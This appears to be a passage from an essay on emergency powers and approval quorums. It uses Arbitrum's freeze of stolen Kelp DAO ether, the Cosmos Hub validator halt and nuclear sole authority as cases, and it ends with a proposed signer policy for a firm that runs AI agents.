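Arbitrum's council, which takes at least 24 hours on average to act, used its emergency powers to recover stolen money in April 2026. Over a weekend, thieves had taken about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues tokens backed by ether. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council froze 30,766 ether, about a quarter of the total. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* gives the approval as 9-of-12 and the time as 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, 20 April. The council's own notice gives a time one day later, but The Block had published the news by then.

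The council had no narrow tool for freezing one address. *Security Council Emergency Action* explains that the council replaced the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a message in the name of any address. The council used this version to move the ether out of the thief's address and then put back the original program, all in one step. Only a later decision by Arbitrum's token holders can release the ether.

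People replying to the notice disagree about how much power this showed. One says the council acted within a narrow scope, because it froze the money and left the release to a vote. Another, Robby Greenfield, calls the power "effectively unlimited", because nine people who can replace core programs can do much more than freeze a thief's money. Both are right, because the council used a broad power narrowly. Greenfield also argues for speed, saying that in the same incident the lending service Aave made decisions too slowly to change its risk settings before the damage spread.

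With a 9-of-12 quorum, eight corrupt members cannot approve an action on their own, and the council can still act when three members are absent. However, collecting nine approvals is slow in an emergency. A council could give a smaller quorum only the power to freeze an address for a few days, and still require nine approvals to replace a program.

### A network that its validators halted

Cosmos Hub, a blockchain that connects others, relies on companies called validators, whose machines check and sign its blocks. Each block needs signatures from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so a blocking group with a third of the voting power can halt the chain by stopping work.

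They used this power in September 2026 because of an attack on Neutron, a connected blockchain that was already being wound down. Neutron let holders of its token vote on changes. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to win a vote and took control of two applications that held $9.5 million. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that Neutron had expedited the vote and that the attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before it closed. Other holders had almost no time to respond. A delay between the vote's result and its effect would have given them more time.

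Neutron paused, and then the Hub's validators halted the Hub for 24 hours and 48 minutes. The attacker had moved only about $1.8 million to Ethereum. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, estimates that this was about 20% of the stolen funds and that the rest was stuck on the halted networks. The halt therefore saved over $7 million, but it also froze every other user's transactions for a day.

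During the halt, the validators also moved the attacker's tokens to a multisignature wallet controlled by a group of validator companies. White puts the amount at about 1.73 million tokens and Whale Alert at 1.23 million. A halt alone is easy to reverse, but the validators used this one to seize property. Arbitrum's council left the release of funds to a vote of token holders, whereas here companies from the group that seized the tokens also control them.

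### Whether the emergency route becomes the ordinary one

The main objection to a fast emergency route is that people come to use it for everything, and the few who control it end up deciding what the larger quorum was meant to decide. Each use is reasonable on its own, because the danger is real and the ordinary route is slower, so the ordinary route can fall out of use without anyone deciding to abolish it.

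Cosmos gives some support for this. In August 2026 the developers of its software urged several connected networks to halt after thieves exploited a shared flaw (The Defiant's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains To Halt*). The Hub itself halted in September, and about ten weeks later its validators halted it again to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited (CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026)). Two halts are too few to tell whether halting is becoming a habit or there was a run of serious flaws, but the reason for halting did broaden from a theft in progress to a possible theft.

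The best historical case is the US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman kept the decision for himself so that no "dashing lieutenant colonel" could make it. At first, this requirement reduced the number of people who could start a nuclear attack.

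The usual argument for the rule today is that one person can decide quickly. Concern for speed also weakened attempts to give others a say. Agreements to consult allies made exceptions for urgency. Under NATO's 1962 guidelines, for example, the United States and Britain would consult the other members "if time permits." Because the duty to consult matters only in emergencies, such an exception leaves little of it.

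The need for speed can also make a safeguard ineffective while it formally stays in place. Blair (2015), a researcher who had served in Minuteman crews, wrote that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, already set on the panel. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a missile. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting and a launch checklist with no step for entering a code. In 1977 the Air Force began sending a real code with the launch order because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep. If Blair is right, the earlier code did not delay crews, but it would not have stopped an unauthorized launch.

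Designers of emergency powers usually reply with four limits: narrow powers, expiry, later ratification and publication. They don't protect equally well.

Narrow emergency powers protect best because they limit the harm even if people use the emergency route every day. An attacker who steals one key can stop the firm's agents, but the worst result is that they sit idle. Narrow powers fail in an emergency that nobody foresaw. If Arbitrum's council had been able only to pause the network, it could have held the stolen ether in place but would have frozen everyone else's money too. The firm should decide its emergency powers in advance and require four signers for anything else.

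The firm should let emergency permissions expire but keep stops in force until the signers lift them. A set end date would have cancelled the leftover permission behind the Ronin theft. If a stop lapsed by itself after three days, however, the agents would restart with no approvals, and a thief could wait for that.

Ratification means that a larger group confirms an emergency action afterwards. It matters only if refusing can still change the outcome. Arbitrum's token holders have that power because the ether stays frozen until they decide, whereas a vote on a payment already sent would be a formality. People also tend to approve what someone has already done, and in the tests with Claude Code they approved readily even beforehand. The firm's system should automatically reverse any emergency repair by an agent after three days unless three signers ratify it. It should warn the signers a day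 before the reversal, because undoing a good repair reopens the security hole.

Publication lets people outside the quorum object. After Arbitrum's council published its method and transactions, readers in the same thread asked for rules on when the council may act, who may request action and what it must report. One pointed out that no published criteria existed. These were the right questions, but publication didn't oblige anyone to answer them, so it works better if the criteria are set first. The firm can write down what counts as an emergency and report each use of emergency powers to its board, which includes people who don't sign.

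The firm can also make the emergency route faster without reducing the work it takes. An ordinary approval takes 15 minutes of signers' time. If an emergency repair needs one signer immediately, three to ratify it and a half-hour written report, it takes 50 minutes, so signers have no reason to use it to save effort. Stops shouldn't require the report, because a signer who hesitates over paperwork might let a real emergency continue.

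None of the four limits applies to a nuclear launch order, which is broad, immediate and impossible to reverse or ratify. The objection therefore holds for a launch order, and the remaining remedy is to require a second person to agree, which slows the decision somewhat. The objection is weaker against a power that can only stop an action, because one person holding that power can do little lasting harm.

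### A policy for the firm

The table gives the firm a quorum for each power. Irreversible actions include large payments to new suppliers and changes to permissions. The times are averages based on the firm's assumed reply times. The blocking column counts people who refuse on purpose.

| Power | Who must approve | Stolen keys needed to misuse it | Signers needed to block it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
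| Routine action | Any 3, singly or in advance as an envelope; 4 if someone objects in writing | 3 | 2 | 23.5 minutes |
| Irreversible action | Any 3, then a 24-hour wait in which any signer can veto; or any 4 at once | 4, or 3 if the honest signers miss the notice | 2 | 24 hours, or 38.5 minutes with 4 |
| Stop | Any 1, once; then 2 until three signers renew the right | 1 | All 5 | 6 minutes |
| Restore | The signer who ordered the stop and 2 others; or the other 4 | 4 if an honest signer ordered the stop | 2 | 36 or 62.5 minutes |
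| Change of signers | As for an irreversible action, with a wait of seven days | 4, or 3 if the honest signers miss the notice | 2 | Seven days, or 38.5 minutes with 4 |

For changes to permissions, the two routes replace the plain 4-of-5 quorum recommended earlier. An attacker with three stolen keys succeeds only if both honest signers miss the notice, so the yearly takeover risk is 0.00016%, about twice that of 4-of-5. But three working keys are enough to act, so the risk of lockout from lost keys falls from 2.3% to 0.12%. If a takeover costs $100 million and a lockout $100,000, the expected loss drops from $2,338 a year to about $270. A 5-of-7 quorum has a higher expected loss, $382 a year, and requires two more signers.

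The saving depends on people reading the notices. It disappears once both honest signers miss the same notice more than about 28% of the time, which happens if each independently misses about half. If nobody reads the notices, the arrangement is an ordinary 3-of-5 quorum with a day's delay, and the expected loss is about $7,900. A firm that can't keep its signers reading the notices should stay with 4-of-5.

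Changing signers needs the strictest rule, because whoever can replace signers can obtain every other power in the table. If three signers could do it immediately, they could replace the other two and then approve anything. The wait is seven days because the signer facing removal may be on holiday. When someone has stolen a key, a week is too long, so one signer should stop the agents immediately, and the four signers whose keys were not stolen should replace the stolen key together. If a second key is missing and the thief vetoes the replacement of the stolen one, the firm needs its separate recovery quorum.

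Any change to the table itself should follow the rule for a change of signers.
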